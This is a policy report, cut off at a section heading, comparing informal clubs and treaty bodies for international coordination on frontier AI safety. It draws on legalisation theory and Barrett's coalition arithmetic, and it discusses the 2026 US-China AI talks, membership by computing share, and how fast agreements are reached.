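# Informal Clubs and Treaty Bodies for Coordinating Frontier AI Safety

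## What informal clubs and treaty bodies are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Frontier AI safety is the effort to learn what harm these models could do and to prevent it. The feared harms range from help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks to systems that act against the interests of their makers. Much of the practical work is pre-deployment testing, in which a company or government office tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. Governments that opened an office for this often called it an AI safety institute, and people still use that term for all such offices, including those that have since changed their names.

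A government can regulate the companies on its territory, but that does not protect it from companies in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips, while borders do little to limit access to many of the models. A country with strict rules therefore remains exposed to systems that laxer countries allow.

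Competition makes the problem worse. Major powers and leading companies are racing for the economic and geopolitical rewards of AI, and a state that holds its own companies back bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit. Some will be free riders, who gain from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Each state may be willing to be careful only if its rivals are. To get out of this position, states and companies have to make promises to one another, which they can do through a small informal group or an organisation founded in law.

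### The legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, which takes this definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adds that a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Conventions, protocols and charters can all be treaties. A "declaration" is also a treaty if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties, but some declarations only state aspirations.

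Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to carry it out. If the treaty must also be ratified, signing only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the state's final consent, and the time before it lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty binds the states that have consented once it enters into force. Most treaties with many parties require a minimum number of ratifications first, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state. This can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, after 35 ratifications.

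Soft law consists of written commitments that guide conduct but are not legally binding, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and many declarations. The term is widely used, but Guzman and Meyer (2010) found in *International Soft Law* that scholars still had no consensus on it.

An informal club is a group of states, agencies or companies that coordinates without a treaty or legally binding duties. A treaty body is an organisation or organ founded by a treaty, which defines its powers and duties. Some writers use "treaty body" more narrowly. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI, uses the term only for small secretariats that support one treaty and puts the World Health Organization in a separate class. The wider sense covers both and is more useful for comparing forms.

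The closest academic concept to the informal club is the informal intergovernmental organisation. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define it as a high-level association of three or more states that has explicitly shared expectations and recurrent meetings but no treaty or secretariat. The G7 fits this definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links AI safety institutes, probably does not, because the definition excludes networks of lower-level officials who cannot make broad political commitments for their states. The Frontier Model Forum clearly does not, because its members are AI companies. The research on informal organisations of states therefore applies to two of the most important AI clubs only by analogy.

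### Formality and strength

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of an arrangement into three measures. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. Because each can be high while the others are low, the three measures describe these arrangements better than a single scale from weak and informal to strong and legal. The examples below follow the paper's coding.

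| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| UN specialised agencies, World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
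| G7 | Low | Low | Low |

The UN agencies have founding treaties and large staffs, yet the norms they administer are mostly non-binding. Even a binding clause can require very little. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances, so a breach would be hard to prove.

The Financial Action Task Force is the opposite case. Governments created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, but it has no founding treaty, and E-International Relations classes it as an informal intergovernmental organisation. It scores low on obligation, but its standards are detailed. It also publicly lists countries with weak controls, whether or not they are members, which can make banks wary of doing business there and put strong pressure on their governments.

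The three measures have limits. A precise rule does not always constrain more than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, a "drive slowly" sign may slow down drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision can also limit delegation, since a rule that spells everything out leaves the third party little to decide. The United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime at the 1998 conference on an international criminal court for that reason. The measures also miss some of what clubs do. In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) show that states can make decisions collectively in an informal body without delegating anything to it or taking on any legal duty.

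The most important point for anyone designing an AI arrangement is that legalisation describes rules and procedures, not compliance with them. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask whether more legal rules produce more compliance.

### Why states choose one form or the other

In the classic account of informality, *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) argues that states choose informal agreements to avoid a visible national pledge, escape the political obstacles of ratification, agree quickly and quietly, and keep the freedom to change or abandon the deal later. States can use them even when the stakes are high, as they did to end the Cuban missile crisis. The drawback is that informal promises are equivocal, and states stake less of their reputation on keeping them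 than they do with a treaty.

The history of SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows a problem that quiet restraint between AI rivals could also face. The United States never ratified the treaty, but in March 1981 the State Department announced that the country would not undercut it if the Soviets reciprocated. President Reagan kept criticising the agreement, did not publicly confirm the policy until late May 1982, and left unclear which parts the United States would observe. By the middle of the decade each government was accusing the other of violations. The arrangement lasted several years, but neither side could say exactly what the other had promised.

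Lipson's list of motives is persuasive, but his argument has less empirical support. Twenty years later, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of it.

The case for treaties starts from that same weakness in informal promises. Guzman (2003) describes treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as tools that each worsen the consequences of breaking an agreement, which makes the original promise more believable. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the three measures, accept this as the basic advantage of hard law, meaning precise and binding rules with a third party to apply them. They then explain why states so often settle for softer law, and their reasons all seem to apply to frontier AI. Softer law is easier to agree on, requires states to give up less sovereignty, lets states with different interests compromise, and leaves room to learn when nobody yet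 knows how a problem will develop.

Abbott and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether the difference between binding and non-binding agreements matters much in practice, at least without strong delegation. States take great care over the wording of agreements, which suggests that they think the difference matters. Hard and soft law can also work against each other, according to Shaffer and Pollack (2010) in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*.

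In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (2011) moved the question from single agreements to standing organisations. They argue that informal bodies complement formal ones when states are very unsure of each other's preferences or of the facts, because informal bodies offer a low-risk place to find a common position. Informal bodies replace formal ones when states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A government may therefore choose a club so that nobody can enforce its commitments.

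Vabulas and Snidal's later data set lists 149 informal bodies since 1815. Security is the central concern of 32% of them, compared with 4% of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal attribute the difference to autonomy and secrecy, since an informal body takes no formal votes and need not leave a paper trail. One of the 149 is the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which 35 states apply a common export policy to a tightly specified list of equipment, with no legal duty to do so. The data set is probably the best evidence that states can use informal bodies for serious security matters, but it shows how often states choose them and provides little evidence of how well they work.

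The growth figures should also be read with caution. Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance* reports a rise from 27 informal bodies in 1990 to over 140, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. An earlier count, also starting from 27, had reached just 72. Some of the difference is real growth, and some is probably due to better searching. It is also unclear exactly which bodies should count, since the data set comes with 235 "close calls", more than the number of bodies it includes.

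Vabulas and Snidal mostly assume that states pick the form that suits the problem. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) argues that states may also choose informality because domestic politics rules out a formal body or because officials want to keep their independence, and that when states disagree, power helps decide whose preference wins. If Roger is right, the existence of an informal AI body is poor evidence that informality suits AI, because states may have chosen it only because the US Senate would have refused to ratify a treaty.

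The last of the classic arguments is about how many states should take part. A minilateral arrangement involves a few selected states, rather than all states or only two. Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it. In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím wrote that the world should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree, and should bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a given problem. He put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. He expected the excluded countries to call the approach undemocratic, and answered that any country willing to follow the rules could join later.

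*Debating “Minilateralism”*, a 2009 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, broadly agreed with Naím but asked how to determine the right number of states and which ones to include. It also warned that small groups can become rival blocs and prevent a wider agreement, and cited Stephen Walt's point that small groups achieve little when the great powers disagree. Naím's pessimism about large negotiations has proved only partly right, since nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015. His argument is also about how many states take part, which is separate from the form their agreement takes, since three states can sign a treaty and a hundred can issue a non-binding declaration.

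The Carnegie Endowment judged in March 2024 that binding conventions on AI would be impossible for many issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would begin with non-binding agreements. Six months later the Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature. This is evidence that AI treaties are possible, but weaker evidence that a treaty on frontier safety is, because the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and states its duties in general terms.

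### The bodies active in December 2026

AI governance is a crowded field. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft classification of AI policy instruments that needed eight layers in 2020 and fifteen by 2025. The table covers only the international bodies that matter most for frontier AI, plus two from finance whose long records help in judging the others. The list of the Network's members comes from the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

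| Body | Members | Legal basis | Own staff | Binding duties | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | None; founded in 2024 as a network of institutes | No; the institutes do the work | None | Common methods for testing AI models |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 | US non-profit association | Yes, small | None in international law | Safety research and information sharing among companies |
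| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | G7 governments | Political declarations of 2023 | No; the OECD runs its reporting | None | Voluntary code of conduct, with company reports |
| OECD | 38 states in 2025 | Treaty of 1960 | Yes | None from its AI Principles | Shared AI principles, definitions and policy data |
| European Union | 27 states | EU treaties and the AI Act | Yes, including an AI Office | Yes, on companies too | Regulating AI in its own market |
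| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify, European or not | Treaty opened for signature in 2024 | Council of Europe staff | Yes, in general terms, for parties once in force | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | UN staff support it | None | Regular scientific assessments |
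| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with other participants | The same resolution | UN staff support it | None | Yearly discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intended for states; China proposed it in 2025 | Intergovernmental organisation, as proposed | Shanghai headquarters, as proposed | Depends on its founding text | Cooperation on AI development and governance |
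| Financial Action Task Force (finance) | About 40 governments and regional organisations | Mandate from ministers, no treaty | Secretariat at the OECD | None in law | Standards against money laundering, with reviews |
| Basel Committee (finance) | Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Charter without legal force | Secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements | None in law | Standards for bank supervision |

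The rows for the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization describe their design, so anyone relying on either would need to check which states have joined since. The two UN bodies fall between the two forms because a resolution created them, although a treaty founded the United Nations itself. Several of the bodies are based on treaties, but only the European Union and the Council of Europe convention clearly create legal duties specific to AI.

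### Four measures for comparing them

This report compares clubs and treaty bodies on speed, legitimacy, information sharing and enforcement. Either can easily claim to do well on these measures, so it matters what counts as evidence.

The speed of a club or treaty body should be measured from the date someone proposes a rule to the date members change what they do. For a treaty, that is some time after entry into force, and for a club, some time after the press release. The time it takes to revise a rule also counts, perhaps more than the time to write it, given how fast the models change. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 can often move faster because their members are already somewhat aligned. If such a club acts faster than a treaty body whose members are rivals, the reason may therefore be alignment rather than informality.

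A body is legitimate when those affected by its rules accept its right to set them. Members' own statements are therefore weak evidence of legitimacy. Outsiders' actions are better evidence, such as adopting a standard without pressure, rejecting it, voting against it or setting up a competing body. If a country adopts a rule because its banks or chip supplies are at risk, the adoption reflects enforcement and is very weak evidence of legitimacy.

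Information sharing succeeds when a party receives something it did not already have, early enough to act on it. Meetings and published guidance show little more than contact between the parties. Participants at an April 2026 forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues called disclosure the foundation that makes voluntary frameworks work, so how well a club shares information partly determines how it performs on the other measures. Information sharing is also the hardest measure to observe, because the confidentiality that encourages sharing hides both its successes and its failures.

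Enforcement means that a party keeps a commitment even when it would gain by breaking it. Compliance with a rule that a company or state would have followed anyway is almost no evidence of enforcement. The best evidence is whether anyone detected a breach, whether the offender was penalized, and whether it then changed its behavior. The penalty may be legal, or it may be the loss of an exclusive benefit, which is something valuable that only members get, such as chips, model access or warnings. Detection depends on verification, the gathering of evidence independent of a party's own word. Peer review, in which members assess one another's compliance and usually publish a report, can supply some of that evidence if the reviewers look beyond what the reviewed party chose to show them.

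## Working out what must be coordinated and which states must take part

Before choosing an agreement's form or members, a designer has to know what a state could gain by breaking it. Some agreements are self-enforcing because a state that broke one would only hurt itself. Others collapse as soon as one member sees an advantage in leaving. Frontier AI safety includes both kinds of problem, and some in between.

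### Three types of problem

The easiest problems need only a common method. If every AI safety institute reports its tests for biological weapons knowledge in a different format, nobody can compare the results, and companies have to go through much the same test several times. All the institutes gain from agreeing on one format, and an institute that later went back to its own would mainly make its own results less useful. They may argue over which format to choose, since each would like to keep its own, but nobody has to enforce the choice afterwards. A club whose experts meet regularly is therefore enough, and legal duties would add little and would slow the work down.

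Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, similarly found that experts considered capacity building, incident reporting and shared lists of risk types the most feasible areas for countries to cooperate on soon. None of these requires a state to reveal sensitive details. This was a student project focused on Latin America, so it is weak evidence about what the United States and China would accept. Countries that start with a common method can also end up using different ones. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that experts at a July dialogue thought the two countries might divide over standards for AI agents. In the same month, a Chinese state academy launched its own international initiative for pooling model tests.

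Matched safeguards are harder. Each state is willing to act, but only if it is sure enough that the others will. For example, several countries could require their developers to build in strong protections against helping with biological weapons. If only one country does so, people with bad intentions can use a model from another country. Suppose a state loses 1 by adopting the safeguard and gets back 3 if every state adopts it, but nothing otherwise. It gains 2 overall if all act and loses 1 if it acts while another does not, so it should act only if it thinks the chance of all the others acting is above one in three. With nine other states, each 90% likely to act independently of the rest, that chance is 39%. With nineteen others it is 14%, so no state acts even though all of them wanted to.

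A small club can solve this kind of problem if its members can see one another's safeguards. A treaty that takes effect only after a minimum number of ratifications also helps, because no state has to commit itself alone. Payments between states may also matter when the least careful party determines how well everyone is protected. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* finds that equal players need no agreement in this case, but that agreements between unequal players fail unless some of them pay others. For AI, that could mean rich states giving poorer ones the tests and staff to protect their models.

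Slowing a race is the hardest case to coordinate, because each state gains by defecting whatever the others do. If the leading developers slow down, everyone gets more time to learn how to control the technology, but a state that carries on gets that benefit too and also takes the commercial and military lead. Slowing down has support inside the industry. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government in July to help pace development, but Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down.

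The race may not always belong in this class. A government that expected an uncontrollable system to ruin it, no matter who built it, would want to stop if its rival stopped, and the problem would become one of matched safeguards. The sort of arrangement governments need therefore depends partly on what they believe about the danger. For now the pessimistic reading fits better. President Trump said at the September summit with China that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

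A club struggles with a race because its members always have a reason to leave or cheat, and it cannot legally bind them. It is only partly true that a race therefore needs a treaty.

### An example with ten equal states

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same difficulty in environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so states must find it in their own interest to join and stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) reduces the problem to simple arithmetic, which works just as well for a pact to slow AI.

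In a model with ten equal states, a state that restrains its developers gives up 3.5 units of benefit, and its restraint provides 1 unit to each of the ten, itself included. If *k* states restrain their developers, each of them ends up with *k* − 3.5 units, and each of the others with *k*.

| States that restrain themselves | Gain of each restrained state | Gain of each other state | Total gain |
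|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

No state will act alone, since it would lose 2.5. Three states would lose 0.5 each, so they will not act either. Four would gain 0.5 each, and their coalition is stable. If one leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the gain of the state that left falls from 0.5 to zero.

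A fifth member can leave without ending the coalition, because the other four still gain from restraint. It gets 4 by leaving and 1.5 by staying, so it leaves. The coalition therefore stays at four, and the total gain across all ten is 26, compared with 65 if all ten took part. Each of the six outsiders gains eight times as much as each member.

*Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) gives the general rule that the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members gain by acting together. Its size is a state's cost of acting divided by the benefit that state gets from its own action, rounded up. Here the ratio is 3.5, so the coalition has four members.

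The ten states cannot hold the agreement together by threatening to end their restraint if anyone leaves, because they would not carry out the threat. After one departure, the remaining nine still get 5.5 each from restraint, and would have to give all of it up to punish one state. Barrett assumes that governments can meet and renegotiate, and that they would drop a punishment that hurts them all. His result depends heavily on this assumption. In older theory of repeated games, which leaves it out, any number of patient states can cooperate by threatening one another. Barrett's version seems closer to how diplomats behave, but a reader who believes states would carry out costly threats has reason to be more optimistic about cooperation.

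Most discouragingly, Barrett concludes that self-enforcing agreements can include nearly every country only when there is little to gain from them. If restraint cost only 1.5, the possible gain would rise to 85, but the stable coalition would shrink to two states and achieve only 17 of that. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten would take part, for a total gain of 5. Full membership is therefore poor evidence that an AI body is achieving much.

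To test whether a binding agreement would attract more states, Barrett assumed that states always keep the treaties they sign. In cases like the ten-state example, the coalition does not grow at all. Under international law, states must keep the treaties they sign, but they are free not to sign, so the fifth state stays out. This is the main reason to doubt that a treaty on slowing AI would succeed where a club had failed. The legal form helps only if it comes with something that changes what states gain from joining.

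A benefit reserved for members can make full membership stable. With ten members, a state gets 6.5 by staying and 9 by leaving, so no state gains by leaving if it would lose a benefit worth at least 2.5. But a benefit that is too small can shrink the stable coalition. If it is worth 2, three states can profitably carry on after a fourth has left, so the threat of collapse no longer keeps the fourth from leaving, and the stable coalition falls to two.

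Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade between parties and outsiders and has nearly every country as a member. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such trade restrictions. But linking trade to another problem does not always secure full cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite earlier work by William Nordhaus in which tariffs led to full, partial or no cooperation on climate, depending on the tariff and the harm that carbon does.

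### Where AI departs from the example

In a race, an outsider gains more from others' restraint than the members do, because it gets the same added safety and also catches up or pulls ahead. Barrett's model excludes this case, in which members are harder to keep. If each restrained state gave an outsider 1.5 instead of 1, a state leaving a coalition of ten would get 13.5 instead of 9, and the exclusive benefit needed to keep it would rise from 2.5 to 7. The chips or model access on offer may be worth that much to a small country, but probably not to one that expects to win the race.

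The example also treats restraint as all or nothing and assumes everyone can see who is restrained. Governments can slow some kinds of AI work and not others, and they may be able to hide a training run. They also disagree about the numbers. Nobody knows how much they would lose from a year's delay or how much safer it would make anyone, and a government that doubts the danger will estimate the benefit at near zero.

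The companies that build the models are in a different legal position from states. Barrett notes that firms can sign enforceable contracts if their cooperation is legal, but may be unable to negotiate openly if it is not. Companies can easily write a shared test into a contract, but a promise between competitors to slow down might break competition law, so they may need a government's permission first.

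Experiments offer some hope, because fewer people free-ride in them than theory predicts. Kolstad cites one study in which 23% of participants contributed nothing, while many others cooperated as long as other people did. Free-riding grew when groups repeated the game and fell when participants could talk to each other. These results may apply in part to the officials who meet in a club, but much less to governments. Kolstad also finds that concern for others shrinks the stable coalition, because fewer members are needed before acting seems worthwhile.

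### Dropping the assumption of equal states

Equality is the assumption that fails most badly. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, the UN scientific panel's 2026 report put about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The United States alone therefore has about the same share of this computing power as Naím's 20 largest polluters had of greenhouse gas emissions.

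Concentration shortens the list of members but makes agreement between them harder. Suppose full restraint still gives each of the ten states 10 and still costs 35 altogether, but costs and effects follow the computing shares. One state has 75%, another has 15%, and the other eight have 1.25% each. The largest would bear 26.25 of the cost and receive a benefit of 10, so it would lose 16.25 even if everyone joined. The second would gain 4.75 and the small ones about 9.6 each. The world would still be 65 better off, and the winners could compensate the loser. Kolstad similarly concludes that coalitions of members with similar wealth are more likely to be stable, and that unequal ones may need payments between members.

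These figures assume that the largest state values safety no more than a small one does. If it valued safety about three times as much, it would be better off under full membership. A US government that took the danger more seriously could therefore change the outcome more than any clause in an agreement could.

The shares also give a rough idea of what different clubs could cover.

| Members | Share of this computing power | What the club could cover | What it would miss |
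|---|---|---|---|
| US and China only | About 90% | Incident alerts, matched safeguards and, in principle, a slowdown | Smaller developers; models already published |
| US and allies, without China | 75% to 85% | Common tests, confidential findings, safeguards on members' models | Chinese models, including those that members' own companies use |
| China and partners, without the US | 15% to 25% | The same for Chinese models, plus help for developing countries | Most of the largest training runs |
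| Neither | 10% at most | Test methods, research, conditions for selling AI in members' markets | The decision to build the most capable models |

Computing power is a weaker guide to which states must take part than it seems, mainly because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Computing power shows who can train a large model, but once the model is published, people in a country with no large supercomputer can run it and remove its safeguards, and the government of the country that trained it cannot recall it. A small developer outside the club can therefore undo a safeguard that covers 90% of the computing power. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes developers around the world turning to Chinese open models because they perform well at little or no cost.

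A club without China can still study many Chinese models, because institutes anywhere can test open-weight models without permission. However, it can test them only after their release, when a warning may come too late.

The shares probably exaggerate the American lead as well. China has a fifth as much of this computing power as the United States, but in March 2026 its best model was only 2.7% behind the best US model on the Arena benchmark, according to Fudan's analysis. A computer's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres. A better membership test would consider computing power along with whether a state's developers have trained a model near the frontier and whether they publish models that others could misuse.

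### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, which together hold about 90% of AI computing power, form the smallest club that could affect every frontier AI problem. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University, a second round of talks never reached the agenda after the US administration changed in early 2025.

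When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to restart the dialogue. China announced the restart without giving a date, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. This is an easy place to start, since terrorists and criminals are a common enemy and neither government has to limit itself.

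The White House announced that the September summit in Washington had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matched the White House's on the essentials and put the next round in November. Bessent later said the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

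At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, Xi called more broadly for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments had promised a separate session of the dialogue for November, but AsiaOne's report does not mention one. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

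These talks fit the theory quite well. Testing practice is a common-method problem, and human control of weapons is a matched safeguard. Neither government has agreed to slow down. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation.

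The talks were also fast, with about four months between the agreement to talk and the agreement on an incident channel. However, there is no public evidence yet that either side has used the channel or changed how it tests models. The talks are also fragile because officials prepared the September deal during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes, so a dispute over tariffs could stop them. And with only two members, the club ends if either one leaves.

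### Allies first, or China from the start?

The case for beginning with allies rests on trust and bargaining power. An attacker could use a detailed finding about how a model helps with cyberattacks as instructions, so few governments would give one to a rival. Allies can agree sooner, and China could join later on existing terms. In the meantime, the United States and its partners could use their lead. Bessent argues that China wants to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead. Anthropic argued in May that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models, and that loopholes in the controls on them could let Chinese companies close the gap to a few months. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

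Chinese scholars make the opposite case. Sun Chenghao argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that no framework for governing a technology can work without both China and the United States, while denying that this means a "G2" that decides for everyone. Xiao Qian adds that a government may mistake another country's AI failure for a deliberate attack. That danger exists mainly between rivals, so a channel that connects only allies does not address it. Sun and Xiao work at Tsinghua University and their position is close to their government's, but that does not weaken the point about mistaken attacks. Some American researchers also want direct talks, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the May agreement a significant outcome that had received too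 little attention.

Whether China must take part from the start depends largely on how long the US lead is. If it were several years, allies could slow down together, set the rules and still be ahead when China joined. But Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models were only months behind. The allies know that with a lead that short, slowing down without China would mostly give it away.

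The promise of chips as a reward for joining later may also lose its value. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more US controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese-made chips had more than 41% of China's market for AI accelerators in 2025, and Bessent has noted that China places few orders for the best chip it is allowed to buy. But he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, the reward would keep some of its value for a while.

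Another drawback of waiting is that outsiders can form their own groups in the meantime. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia but no major Western democracy, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at the July dialogue thought it offered more show than commitment, but worried that it and Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on chip and mineral supplies, would entrench the division into two camps. On climate, however, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* makes much the same case as Naím for small talks, and adds that emissions would still fall if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. This probably does not apply to an AI race, where one camp's restraint helps the other overtake it, but it may well apply to safeguards that each camp wants for its own protection.

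Members of an alliance also have unequal power. Many of Pax Silica's signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to US models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If the US rejects a common rule, its allies are left with at most 10% of the computing power and very little to bargain with.

Whether China should take part from the start depends on the problem. Allies should begin sharing confidential test findings without China, because trust matters most there and a partial membership still produces most of the benefit. Incident alerts and matched safeguards need China from the start, and the 2026 talks show that it will at least discuss them. A slowdown that leaves out either the United States or China is not worth negotiating. Initial membership matters less for test formats, since others can adopt a good format later, but inviting Chinese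 experts early would make two rival formats less likely.

### Signs of a badly drawn membership

Nobody can get the membership exactly right in advance, so a club needs to know what a mistake looks like. Some signs suggest that it is too small:

- The incidents that worry members most involve models from countries outside the club.
- Members' own companies and public offices switch to outsiders' models, perhaps because these are cheaper or have fewer restrictions.
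- Members keep refusing a rule that they say they want, and give the same absent country as the reason.
- Outsiders set up a body for the same job. They may only want prestige, but if their members begin to use different tests or warning procedures, the club has lost something real.

A club can also be too large. Members may stop sharing sensitive information in full meetings and form a smaller group to do the substantive work. The rules may require only what every member was already doing, as would happen in Barrett's large coalitions with small gains. A country with no frontier developer and no widely used models may be able to block a decision about safeguards that it would never have to apply.

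The hardest mistake to spot is forming a club of the right size with the wrong members. Ten governments that agree easily can look like a success even when the one developer that matters is in a country outside the club. A useful check is to ask, for each member, what the others would do differently if it left. If they would change nothing, either its membership was not needed for that problem or it could leave and free-ride on the rest. The check should then include what the members would do differently if the most important outsider joined.

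## Reaching an agreement quickly and keeping it current

A group with the right members can still agree too late, or agree on a rule that no longer fits the models by the time it applies. People who call clubs fast and treaties slow usually mean the time it takes to write a text, but four intervals matter:

- from the first proposal to an agreed text
- from the text to the date when members have to act on it
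- from new evidence about the models to a revised rule
- from a change of government to the agreement's collapse

The last interval should be long and the others short. The table gives dates for the first two intervals in two treaties and three club arrangements.

| Arrangement | Form | Proposed | Text agreed | Proposal to text | Text to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | December 2021 | 17 May 2024 | About 29 months | Over 29 months; not in force on 23 October 2026 |
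| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | July 2025 | 16 July 2026 | About 12 months | Counted from 16 July 2026 |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Club | May 2023 | 30 October 2023 | About 5 months | About 18 months to the first company reports |
| US-China incident channel | Club | May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months | No public sign of use |
| Paris Declaration | Club | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 49 days | No deadline in the text |

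The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The convention's count starts in the month when a committee finished a paper on what such a treaty could contain, and the Paris Declaration's count starts on the day of an earlier leaders' statement that the declaration cites. But the declaration also builds on the G7's 2023 work, and counting from then would give three years instead of 49 days.

The table is still fairly good evidence that clubs produce texts sooner, but much weaker evidence that they change anything sooner. The G7 agreed on its code within about five months, but the OECD did not publish the first company reports under it until April 2025, and a report does not prove that a company changed its behaviour.

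### The Council of Europe convention

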